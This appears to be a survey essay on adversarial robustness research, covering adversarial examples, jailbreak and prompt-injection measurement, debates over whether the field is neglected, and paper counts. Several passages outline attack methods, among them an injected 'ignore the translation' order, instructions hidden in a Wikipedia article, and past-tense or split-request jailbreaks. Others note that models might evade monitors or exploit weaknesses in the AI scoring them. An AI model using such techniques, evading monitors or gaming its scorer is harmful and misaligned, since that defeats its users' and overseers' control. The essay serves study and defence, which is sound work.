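# How large the adversarial robustness research effort has been, and what it achieved

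## What adversarial robustness research studies and how its success is measured

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine learning system keeps working as intended when someone is trying to make it fail. Researchers in the field devise attacks and defences, and try to determine whether the defences work. People were already presenting ways to beat learned spam filters in 2004, before today's neural networks, but most of the literature grew out of a discovery about image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "lorry". Since about 2022, much of the work has moved to chatbots and to AI agents, which read documents and act on a user's behalf. The scores reported for chatbots and agents look similar to those for image classifiers but measure different things.

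### Small changes to pictures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made this discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. This worked on every picture they tried. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a whole set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after changes so faint that the paper shows them magnified tenfold. They named such inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, often by a change people barely notice.

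The networks coped much better with random noise than with changes designed to fool them. On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly labelled, while deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Examples made for one model also fooled others with a different design, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, and some fooled networks trained on entirely separate pictures.

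*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes that adversarial examples arise from the weighted sums that make up much of a network. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, every change pushes the sum in the same direction. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the sum shifts by εmn. Because images have many pixels, this shift can be large even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

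The same reasoning yields a one-step attack, which calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the network's error, then moves all the pixels by ε in the harmful direction. The attack took little enough computation to use during training, which made adversarial training practical. This method attacks the training pictures as training proceeds and teaches the model the right labels for the attacked versions. On handwritten digits, it cut the error rate on attacked pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. That figure overstates the method's success, since the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Later work found that when the permitted change was large, networks trained this way had no resistance to an attack that took several steps.

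### The defender's problem as a formula

That later work was by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the defender's problem in the form that became standard:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a picture x with correct label y, the attacker adds whichever change δ from a permitted set S makes the loss L as large as possible. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The symbol E means the average of this worst-case loss over the pictures the model might be given. The defender then chooses the weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts, to make that average as small as possible. Without the "max", the formula describes ordinary training.

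In practice the program attacks the current network in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the picture back into the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, and repeats with the next batch. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. If the loss stays low for every permitted change, no permitted attack can succeed, but nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Defenders therefore train against the worst change they can find, though a worse one may exist.

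Results also depend on the set S of permitted changes. Choosing S is part of stating a threat model, which sets limits on what an attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. In the usual threat model for images, the attacker knows everything about the network, may make only a small change to the image, and aims for any wrong label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defend the assumption of complete knowledge with an old rule of cryptography, that a defence should not rely on keeping its design secret.

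The limit on the size of the attacker's changes is a convention, and in the most common test it is 8/255. A computer stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The limit lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most eight, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change every number in the picture at once, which means 3,072 numbers per picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the usual limit is 4/255. Both limits are meant to keep the changes too small to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of anything else, so that the correct label stays the same.

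*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticized the convention, arguing that 8/255 allows attackers unrealistically large changes, because even simple detectors catch nearly all pictures altered that much by the standard attacks. Carlini and colleagues thought the limit too narrow to describe real attackers, who may rotate a picture or replace it altogether. They still used it as a test because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, though passing is far from enough to show that a model is secure.

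### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and weak attacks

A classifier that labels 950 of 1,000 test pictures correctly has a clean accuracy of 95%. Suppose an attacker then alters each picture within the 8/255 limit, and the classifier still labels 600 correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model, is 60%. The attack caused 350 of the 400 errors, and the classifier had already made the other 50 without it.

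A weaker attack on the same classifier, with a single step per picture, might turn only 200 of the 950 correct answers into wrong ones. A paper could then report a robust accuracy of 75% (750 out of 1,000), even though the classifier has not changed. A picture counts as robust whenever the attack finds no harmful change, either because none exists or because the search was poor. Every attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. This includes the attack that gave 60%, and a better one next year may lower that figure to 50%.

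A certified defence gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, because it comes with a proof, for each picture it covers, that no change within the limit can alter the output. If the proofs cover 400 correctly labelled pictures in the example, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. Croce and colleagues leave such lower bounds off their ranking because they are often far below the true figure.

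A network's measured accuracy can depend on how strong the attack is. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean pictures. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

More steps do not always help, because some defences disrupt the attack's search without removing the weakness. A defence may flatten the signal that tells the attacker which way to change each pixel, so standard attacks fail even though harmful changes still exist. Testers therefore need an adaptive attack, which they design with knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because defenders have to show that no attack works. Without a proof, the only evidence they can offer is that competent people tried hard to break the defence and failed. By their account, most researchers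 who proposed defences had not tried hard enough, and others soon broke most published defences.

RobustBench is a public ranking created to standardize how robustness is measured. It tests every entry with the same four attacks in turn, excludes designs known to obstruct standard attacks without making a model more robust, and lowers an entry's score when outsiders find a stronger attack.

### From pictures to chatbots and agents

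Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help it was trained to refuse. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues explicitly linked jailbreaks to the older field. They used its methods to alter pictures given to models that accept both pictures and text, and got the models to produce toxic language.

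Prompt injection arrived at about the same time. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described an experiment in which Riley Goodside asked the language model GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an order to ignore the translation task and write a taunt, and the model wrote the taunt. This is only a prank when the user types both parts, but it becomes a security problem when the text comes from somewhere else. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one attack, they placed an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and tied a second instruction to a particular search query. Prompt injection now usually means hiding instructions in material an AI agent reads to make it act against its user, unlike a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker.

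The problem of adversarial images remained after attention shifted elsewhere, and theorists were still publishing on it, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Why attack success rates are a different kind of number

For language models, researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of targeted behaviours, for which the attack works. Subtracting this rate from 100% does not give robust accuracy. Even for pictures the result would be slightly off. In the example above, robust accuracy was 60%, but the attack succeeded on 350 of the 950 pictures it could spoil, which is 37% rather than 40%. For language models, the two measures have little in common.

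One problem with measuring robustness to jailbreaks is that there is no S, no defined set of changes the attacker may make. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain that image researchers needed a limit because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, so the altered image has to stay close to the original. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, because a model's bomb-making instructions are unwelcome whatever the prompt. Attackers may use role play, very long inputs, nonsense strings or many rounds of conversation, and some threat models also let them retrain the model. Automated search also works poorly on text, and at the time of writing Rando and colleagues judged that the best attacks often came from people. A jailbreak success rate of 5% therefore describes only the attacks that were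 tried, whereas a robust accuracy of 60% on images describes a defined set of changes, even if that set was searched imperfectly.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new attack drew 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the established one drew a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, and sampled fifty responses to each at a high randomness setting. 83% of the requests succeeded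 at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier published comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a somewhat different judge.

That judge is another difficulty, because deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgment, while a wrong label on a picture is a matter of fact. With thousands of answers to grade, the judge is normally another language model. Gao (2026) compared several judges in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, while three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65%. The same answers could therefore make a chatbot look easy or hard to attack, depending on the judge.

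*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were on average barely better than chance. The sample was hard to judge because it contained only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals that make up most of a chatbot's output under attack. But success rates are calculated by counting flagged answers. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate, which resends a request with random typing errors until something gets through, dropped to last place after correction for false alarms.

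Judges can distort comparisons even when they are equally accurate on both sides. Write α for the true success rate. The rate one should expect to observe is then

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless answers it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because its mistakes fall differently on the two, one system appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. The requests can be at fault as well. One set of supposedly forbidden prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps, which hardly any policy forbids.

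A weak attack can only make an image classifier look more robust than it is, but a measured jailbreak success rate can be either too low or too high. Weak attacks lower the rate, while harmless test prompts and judges that are too quick to count an attack as successful raise it. Prompt injection is somewhat easier to measure reliably, because a tester can often check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

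### Three meanings of neglect

People who call adversarial robustness neglected may mean that it received too little effort in total. Effort can be measured in papers, researchers and money, and the number of papers, at least, is not small. Carlini (2018) keeps a reading list that linked to more than 1,000 papers by late 2019, and Croce and colleagues put the number above 3,000 by 2021. But paper counts measure activity, and they include defences that fail against the first serious attack and so improve no one's security. The natural way to judge whether there was too little effort is to check whether robustness improved as effort grew. If it did, a larger field would probably have made more progress. If improvement stalled while the number of papers kept rising, the difficulty of the problem is a better explanation for the limited progress than a lack of effort.

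Whether adversarial robustness research is neglected relative to capabilities work, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, depends on the relative size of the two efforts. A field can produce thousands of papers and still be tiny compared with the spending on larger models. Judging this requires figures for both kinds of work, gathered on the same basis. It also requires evidence that the ratio matters, such as signs that new abilities created new weaknesses faster than defenders could deal with the old ones. Prompt injection may be an example, since it was scarcely a danger until developers let language models read outside material and act on it.

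Another complaint may be that the effort went to the wrong problems. Assessing it requires knowing how papers divide between threat models, and how many deal with attackers that deployed systems face. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a workshop version of their position paper, say that the "vast majority" of research on image classifiers stayed with the narrow problem of small bounded changes. That alone does not establish neglect, because the narrow problem was a sensible place to start if the methods that raise robust accuracy at 8/255 also help against rotated pictures, jailbreaks or injected instructions. Assessing the complaint therefore also requires evidence on whether those methods help in such cases.

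## Four answers to whether neglect explains the lag

Most people who study adversarial robustness agree that it has lagged behind AI systems' other capabilities, but they disagree about why. Some think the problem is so hard that even a large effort has made little progress. Some think researchers worked on the wrong problems, and others that too few of them worked on the systems that matter most. A fourth group thinks the work has belatedly begun to produce partial results, in the form of safeguards that make attacks harder to carry out. These views overlap, and some authors hold more than one.

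### A hard problem and a large effort

Carlini made the bluntest case that the problem is hard in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers in about 2024. Carlini told them that the field had written more than nine thousand papers in ten years and still could not make a network reliably tell a cat from guacamole once someone had tampered with the picture, a task any five-year-old can do.

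The conditions for progress had been unusually good, because attacking an image classifier takes the same kind of calculation as training one. Anyone who can train a network can therefore also find its weaknesses automatically, whereas people have to look for bugs in ordinary software one at a time.

Even so, leading conferences kept accepting badly flawed defences. Carlini demonstrated this with one that had appeared that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The defended network labelled 92% of clean pictures correctly. Under the paper's own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures tested, although an attack is supposed to lower it. Carlini changed one character of the code so that the attack moved the pixels in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. By Carlini's account, even the best defences' scores had levelled off after 2020. Carlini suggested that the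 field had perhaps set itself too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who knows the whole network and can change any pixel, and advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that contains this one.

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, argue that language models have made matters worse because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Besides the missing limit on jailbreaks and the vagueness of "harmful", it is not obvious which inputs should count as attacks. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage will get harmful text without revealing a new weakness. Some defenders of language models also now try to withstand attackers who can retrain the model. Image researchers never allowed this because it would have made the problem meaningless, since anyone could simply train the classifier to be bad. Making a model forget something has become a vague task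 too. It once meant removing the influence of a particular training picture, but it can now mean removing everything a model knows about biological weapons while leaving its knowledge of virology intact.

Defenders can also no longer use their most principled tools, adversarial training and certified defences, because both require a stated set of changes that the attacker may make. Without one, developers train against known attacks, add separate classifiers to catch bad inputs and outputs, or randomly scramble the input in the hope of disrupting an attack. Rando and colleagues point out that none of these methods lets anyone quantify the system's security.

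Evaluation has other problems besides unreliable judges. An attack that fools the chatbot may also fool the model grading it, so a successful attack is recorded as a failure. A defence can use the same model as the judge and block whatever that model would flag, which guarantees a perfect score whether or not the defence works. A chatbot that refuses every request is perfectly safe, so testers also have to measure usefulness, and there is no agreed way to do that for a general-purpose assistant. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which can make earlier experiments impossible to repeat. Rando and colleagues list seven specific difficulties, and jailbreaks and prompt injection each face six of them.

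In February 2025 they warned that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, uses "may be failing" instead. The title also became stronger, changing from a statement that the problems were getting harder to one that the field was not making any progress.

Rando et al. also report their colleagues' objections. One objection is that the problems look harder only because researchers have stopped working on toy problems. On this view, the field could have invented artificial limits for language models, such as confining attacks to a prefix of fixed length, but chose to face real attackers instead. Rando et al. do not rebut this objection, and it is compatible with much of what they say.

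They do answer a second objection, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors. An image classifier must still recognise guacamole while never giving that label to a cat, whereas a chatbot must never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. They reply that attackers can split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless. Some newer defences monitor a model's internal activity for signs of trouble, but researchers once hoped to detect adversarial images in a similar way, and later attacks got past those detectors.

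They propose that researchers who want to understand the problem study small, formal versions of it, as the image researchers did. They see "little hope" for the broader versions if the small ones also go unsolved.

### A large effort on the wrong problems

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) covers much the same history but puts more of the blame on researchers. It attributes the lack of progress largely to "a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers" without careful enough testing. Later studies broke more than 50 defences from leading conferences, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences were published.

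Their argument depends mostly on that last detail. The difficulty of the problem can explain why a defence fails, but not why researchers reported that it worked when a known test would have shown otherwise. Such failures also left later researchers with nothing to build on. On this reading, the defence that could be broken by changing a single character is evidence of careless work as much as of a hard problem.

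Schwinn and colleagues fear that research on language models will end up "treading water" in the same way. Academics compete to report high attack success rates against the newest commercial models, which they cannot inspect and which may change before anyone repeats the experiment. Some benchmarks also mix robustness with other things. For instance, they may count it as a security failure when a model reproduces copyrighted text, even if its developer never trained it to avoid doing so and nobody attacked it. The careful outside checking that exposed bad image defences may also become rarer or disappear, because breaking a language model's defences takes far more computing power and human labour than breaking an image classifier's.

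They propose working on smaller problems with clear answers. A researcher could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a simple program can detect, so no judge has to decide what is harmful. Or a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden phrase. The tester then knows that a successful input exists, so if an attack program fails to find one, the attack was too weak. When an ordinary jailbreak attempt fails, the tester can't tell whether the attack was weak or the model was robust.

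Others complain that the problems were too artificial already. Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a survey of research areas for people worried about human extinction, record the criticism that most work alters images in a few particular ways and "ignores more important things", such as large distortions and attacks nobody has foreseen. They do not fully endorse this criticism, though they call long-term threat models underexplored. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, observes that the attacks researchers studied on classifiers, such as putting tape on a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, hardly ever happened in the real world. Schulhoff, who has published research with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also thinks that most people should stop researching new ways to attack AI systems.

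Schwinn and colleagues take the complaint about artificial problems seriously, because it also applies to their own remedy of working on well-defined sub-problems. Image defences that held up well against small bounded changes could fail when someone altered the colours or the weather in a picture. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading language models, and people found that weakness after automated attacks had missed it. Researchers who restrict themselves to well-defined sub-problems might miss similar weaknesses in future.

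The critics who say the effort was misdirected disagree about what researchers should work on instead. Some want narrower problems that allow reliable measurement, and others want realistic problems, even if they are messy. Both groups believe the same number of researchers could have achieved much more.

### Too little effort where it counted

Safety researchers often rate a problem by its importance, its tractability (how readily extra work brings progress) and its neglectedness. Published ratings suggest that neglect doesn't explain the lag. Woodside and Hendrycks gave adversarial robustness three dots for importance, two for tractability and only one for neglectedness, because "numerous researchers" were already working on it. They gave three dots for neglectedness to research on stopping AI systems from seeking power, which had a handful of people working on it. The safety nonprofit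 FAR.AI similarly rated robustness low on neglectedness and low to medium on tractability in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

Both ratings came with qualifications that are the best statement of the case for neglect. Woodside and Hendrycks noted that academics rarely studied the robustness of larger systems because they lacked the computing power. FAR.AI found "comparatively little work" on highly capable, general systems under realistic threat models. It added that people concerned with existential risk had paid the subject little attention, so questions important to them might have gone unstudied.

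FAR.AI says this is partly because safety researchers often assumed that robustness would develop on its own as systems became more capable. Its researchers had tested that assumption on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program 97% of the time. They chose Go because they expected such programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since they are trained to withstand an opponent.

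The attacker that most worries them is an AI system in training, which ordinary robustness research hardly considers. Many plans for making advanced AI safe use a second AI system to supervise the one being trained, for example by scoring its answers. Training then pushes the first system toward answers that score well, including bad answers that exploit some weakness in the scorer. This can happen without a human attacker, and a limit of 8/255 on pixel changes is irrelevant to it.

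If making AI more capable does not also make it more robust, the size of the robustness effort relative to capabilities work matters a great deal. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that progress in general capabilities barely helps adversarial robustness. If so, a small field would fall further behind every year that the rest of AI grew faster. FAR.AI was less categorical, noting for instance that pretraining image classifiers on large general datasets makes them more robust. It proposed plotting robustness and capability against model size and comparing the slopes to see whether the gap was widening. In 2023 it knew of no quantitative law relating robustness to model size.

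FAR.AI also questioned whether a decade of academic research is a large effort. In 2023 few people were losing much money to attacks on AI systems. FAR.AI argued that once a large part of the economy depends on such systems, spending on their robustness could match all of today's spending on information security, or even a nation's defence budget. AI may also be doing some of the research by then. Cryptography is an encouraging precedent. People broke one cipher after another for centuries, and the standard that the US introduced in 1975 was broken in 1999, but its 2001 replacement has withstood intense scrutiny. FAR.AI's subjective guess was a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that it happens only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never happens. These guesses show that FAR.AI expected much larger resources to make a difference.

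They called the existing field "relatively crowded" and did not conclude that more people should join it. They recommended being selective about robustness projects and preferred fault-tolerant alignment, their term for safety methods that still work when an attack fools one of the AI systems involved.

Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety research, has drawn a similar distinction. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. Five were in adversarial machine learning, and four of those were among the funder's favourites. One was a search for alternatives to adversarial training, because that method "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities" when developers apply it to language models, according to the *TAIS RFP* (2025).

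Open Philanthropy's preferences were narrow. It wanted inputs that lead an AI agent to pursue a forbidden goal competently, rather than inputs that confuse the agent, because Open Philanthropy expected confusion to fade as models improve. It cared more about misbehaviour that nobody had tried to provoke than about deliberate attacks. Among alternatives to adversarial training, it accepted only methods that make the model itself behave better, and ruled out those that surround the model with filters and monitors. It considered heavy reliance on monitors risky because both people and misbehaving models might learn to evade them.

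### Late and partial success in safeguards

The people who think the research has produced useful results point largely to those filters and monitors. Schwinn and colleagues explain why they became possible, in a passage listing arguments against their own position. An image classifier outputs only a label, and a second program cannot tell from the word "guacamole" that anything went wrong. A chatbot's answer is text that another model can read and block if it contains instructions for a weapon. An attacker then has to trick the chatbot and also get the request past one filter and the answer past another. Schwinn and colleagues describe the results of such filters as strong.

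When asked after the talk whether text might be easier to defend than images, Carlini agreed that it might, because text gives an attacker far fewer numbers to adjust, but worried about how to tell when a defence had succeeded. Carlini could tell in two days whether an image defence worked, and doubted that anyone in the world could do the same for a language model.

Those who see progress tend to measure it by how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading AI systems since November 2023, looks for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. It has found one in every system it tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. But its experts needed more and more time to find them for certain models and types of request. Computer Weekly reported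 that the time rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes "huge strides" but adds that protection still varies between companies.

FAR.AI has since made a more optimistic argument than in its 2023 essay. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of making each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard for the industry, made up entirely of defences that some developers already run in their products. If that standard is adequate, companies with weak models can secure them by installing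 defences their competitors already use, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

Rando and colleagues know this case and reject most of it. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack, as researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have reported. But they say defenders have made progress against the average attack and "barely improved" against the worst, and that a single rare success can do more damage as models become more capable. They also object that companies rely partly on keeping their safeguards secret, and that layers of undisclosed filters make rigorous outside testing hard. They made these points in February 2025, before any of the four models FAR.AI tested existed.

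### Where the disagreement is factual

Nobody in this debate disputes that the literature is large. The argument that difficulty explains the lag depends only on the total number of papers, but FAR.AI's argument that neglect explains it depends on how much of the work dealt with highly capable systems.

How the work was divided among threat models matters just as much. If a good share of it went to realistic attacks on deployed systems and made no more progress than the rest, misdirection and neglect are both weaker explanations for the lag.

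The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what the research has achieved, because they have different standards for success. A model that takes experts several hours to break is much better protected than one that takes them minutes, but it can still be broken. In its 2023 essay, FAR.AI proposed to call robustness solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, a standard that tolerates many smaller failures. Rando and colleagues want security against the worst attack anyone could devise. Evidence can settle whether attacks are also getting harder for people who know how the safeguards work, and whether this is true beyond a few companies.

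The return on further effort is the hardest to establish and probably matters most to anyone deciding what to fund. If Carlini is right, more papers of the same kind will change little, whereas Schwinn and colleagues would expect better-chosen problems to bring progress without extra researchers. The essay on vulnerable systems expressed hope that far larger budgets would help. Woodside and Hendrycks gave a reason to doubt this in 2022, writing that robustness had no "economically feasible scaling laws", even against very simple attackers. They meant that nobody knew how to improve it affordably by adding data and computing power, as developers had done with capabilities. For layered safeguards, the return depends on whether each improvement increases the effort an attack takes by more than new attack methods, and cheaper AI help in finding them, reduce it.

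## How many papers have been written

Estimates of the number of papers on adversarial robustness range from 298 to about 33,000, mainly because people have counted different things. The smallest covers three conferences and includes only papers that a language model classed first as AI safety and then as adversarial robustness. The largest covers six years of English-language articles under the looser label "adversarial machine learning". Better-defined counts fall between the two, and the longest-running of these stood at about 16,500 papers in September 2026.

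### Carlini's list and its continuation

Besides the reading list for newcomers, Carlini kept a much longer list meant to include every paper on adversarial examples. Carlini called it "unfiltered", so it counts weak papers as well as strong ones, and attacks as well as defences. It had more than 1,000 entries in November 2019 and 13,697 when the updates stopped in September 2025. It grew by an average of about 180 papers a month, but the pace rose over time. Going by Croce and colleagues' figure of 3,000 for 2021, the pace was roughly a hundred a month in the first two years.

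A research group at Waseda University in Tokyo now continues the list automatically, as its *New pages* explains. By 1 September 2026 the group had added 2,806 papers, about 240 for each month since Carlini stopped, bringing the combined total to 16,503. Of the added papers, 226 were from August 2026. At that pace the total would have passed 17,000 by early November.

The group trained a simple classifier on Carlini's entries. It gives high weight to words that appear often in a paper but rarely in others, and combines the weights into a score from 0% to 100%. Every paper that scores at least 40% goes on the list. On papers held back from training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.998, which means that 99.8% of the time it gives a random paper that belongs on the list a higher score than a random paper that does not.

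A classifier that ranks papers this well can still admit many irrelevant ones, because irrelevant papers far outnumber relevant ones. If it screened 200,000 irrelevant papers and wrongly admitted 0.3% of them, 600 of the 2,806 additions would be mistakes, or more than a fifth.

Some of the August titles are clearly about other subjects. More than one in ten of the hundred highest-scoring papers deal with poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from or looks things up in, or with backdoors, which are hidden triggers an attacker plants during training. Both are attacks on machine learning, but neither is an adversarial example in the usual sense. Work on hiding which websites people visit through the anonymity network Tor scored 89%. A method for detecting SQL injection, an old way of attacking website databases, scored 73%, although it uses machine learning to protect ordinary software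 and has little to do with protecting machine learning.

The classifier probably also misses relevant papers. It was trained on a list begun when the field focused on image classifiers, and several August papers on prompt injection against agents and robots scored only between 58% and 70%. Similar papers may well have scored below 40%. The list is therefore a better guide to older work than to newer work.

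These errors hardly change the total, since the additions make up only 17% of it. If a fifth of the additions were wrong, the total would drop from 16,503 to about 15,900. A more serious gap is that the list leaves out articles that appeared only in journals or conference proceedings, because it covers only papers on arXiv, the site where most machine learning researchers post their work.

### Counting papers by who cites whom

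*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) uses a map of the world's scientific literature that does not depend on arXiv. The map is maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University where Toner and Acharya worked. It draws on several large databases and groups papers that cite one another into clusters. Toner and Acharya wanted to know which clusters dealt with AI safety and how large they were.

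The researchers searched clusters of papers for keywords such as "adversarial example", "reward learning" and any form of "interpretable". They kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI, then narrowed these to 13 after reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each. Next, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each cluster, estimated what share of its papers was relevant, and dropped any cluster below 40%. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

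| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | about 5,640 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | about 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | about 2,550 to 2,900 |

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a model, and reward learning tries to have a model learn what people want instead of being given a goal directly. The last column applies the relevance estimates to each cluster. The figure for reward learning is a range because the study's main text and appendix give different estimates for two of its clusters.

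Robustness was the largest of the three areas, with 40% of the papers and about 45% of the relevant ones. Sampling error does not explain its lead. Toner and Acharya give a margin of ten points on each estimate. If every robustness estimate were ten points too high and every interpretability estimate ten points too low, robustness would still lead by about 5,020 papers to 4,700. The decision to drop clusters with few relevant papers does not explain the lead either. Five of the dropped clusters were candidates for interpretability, and including their roughly 530 relevant papers would raise interpretability's total only to about 4,730.

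The choice of keywords matters more. Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift", the problem of a model facing conditions unlike those it was trained in, because researchers use the term throughout machine learning. Their count therefore misses much of the work on accidental failures. This makes adversarial examples look more dominant within robustness than they were, but it doesn't inflate the number of papers on them.

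By far the largest cluster was almost exclusively about creating adversarial examples and defending against them. It had 4,406 papers, of which about 4,230 (96%) were relevant. The other two robustness clusters were more mixed. One had 967 papers on adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors, along with some that used AI for cybersecurity. The other had 781 papers, mostly on testing and verifying machine learning systems. These figures come from a version of the map that CSET replaced in August 2021, so they mostly describe the field before chatbots. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014. They grew slowly from about 2015, then rapidly from around 2017.

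Safety research in general was still a tiny share of AI research. The map contained nearly 2,000 clusters made up mostly of AI papers, with more than 1.9 million papers among them. The eight safety clusters therefore held about 0.8% of the AI literature, and the three robustness clusters 0.3%. Toner and Acharya also said the prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn attention away from related robustness problems.

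### The share of all AI research

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes more recent figures in its Research Almanac, an online collection of statistics on English-language research. The Almanac uses a trained classifier to identify articles about AI safety, wherever they fall in the citation map. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

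The Almanac now covers 2019 to 2024 and includes a new page on adversarial machine learning, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. In the Almanac's country tables, American organisations contributed to 11,829 AI safety articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the world's output. Dividing 11,829 by 0.21 gives a total of about 56,000, which fits the other countries' figures. The rest of this table uses the same method.

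| Topic, 2019–2024 | Approximate total | Share of AI research | Growth in US output | Growth in Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 1.84 million | 100% | 35% | 119% |
| AI safety | 56,000 | 3.0% | 66% | 365% |
| Adversarial machine learning | 33,000 | 1.8% | −9% | 105% |

These totals may be somewhat low. Some articles do not give their authors' affiliations, and ETO may have left those articles out when it calculated the percentages.

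Some of the apparent rise in safety's share of AI research, from 2% to 3% in a single year, may come from changes in ETO's data. ETO attributed about 13,500 of the 45,000 articles in the earlier period (30%) to American authors, but only 11,829 in the later period, even though American output was growing and the later period dropped a quiet year and added a busy one. ETO says that between the two editions it improved its data on authors' affiliations and expanded its system for sorting research by field.

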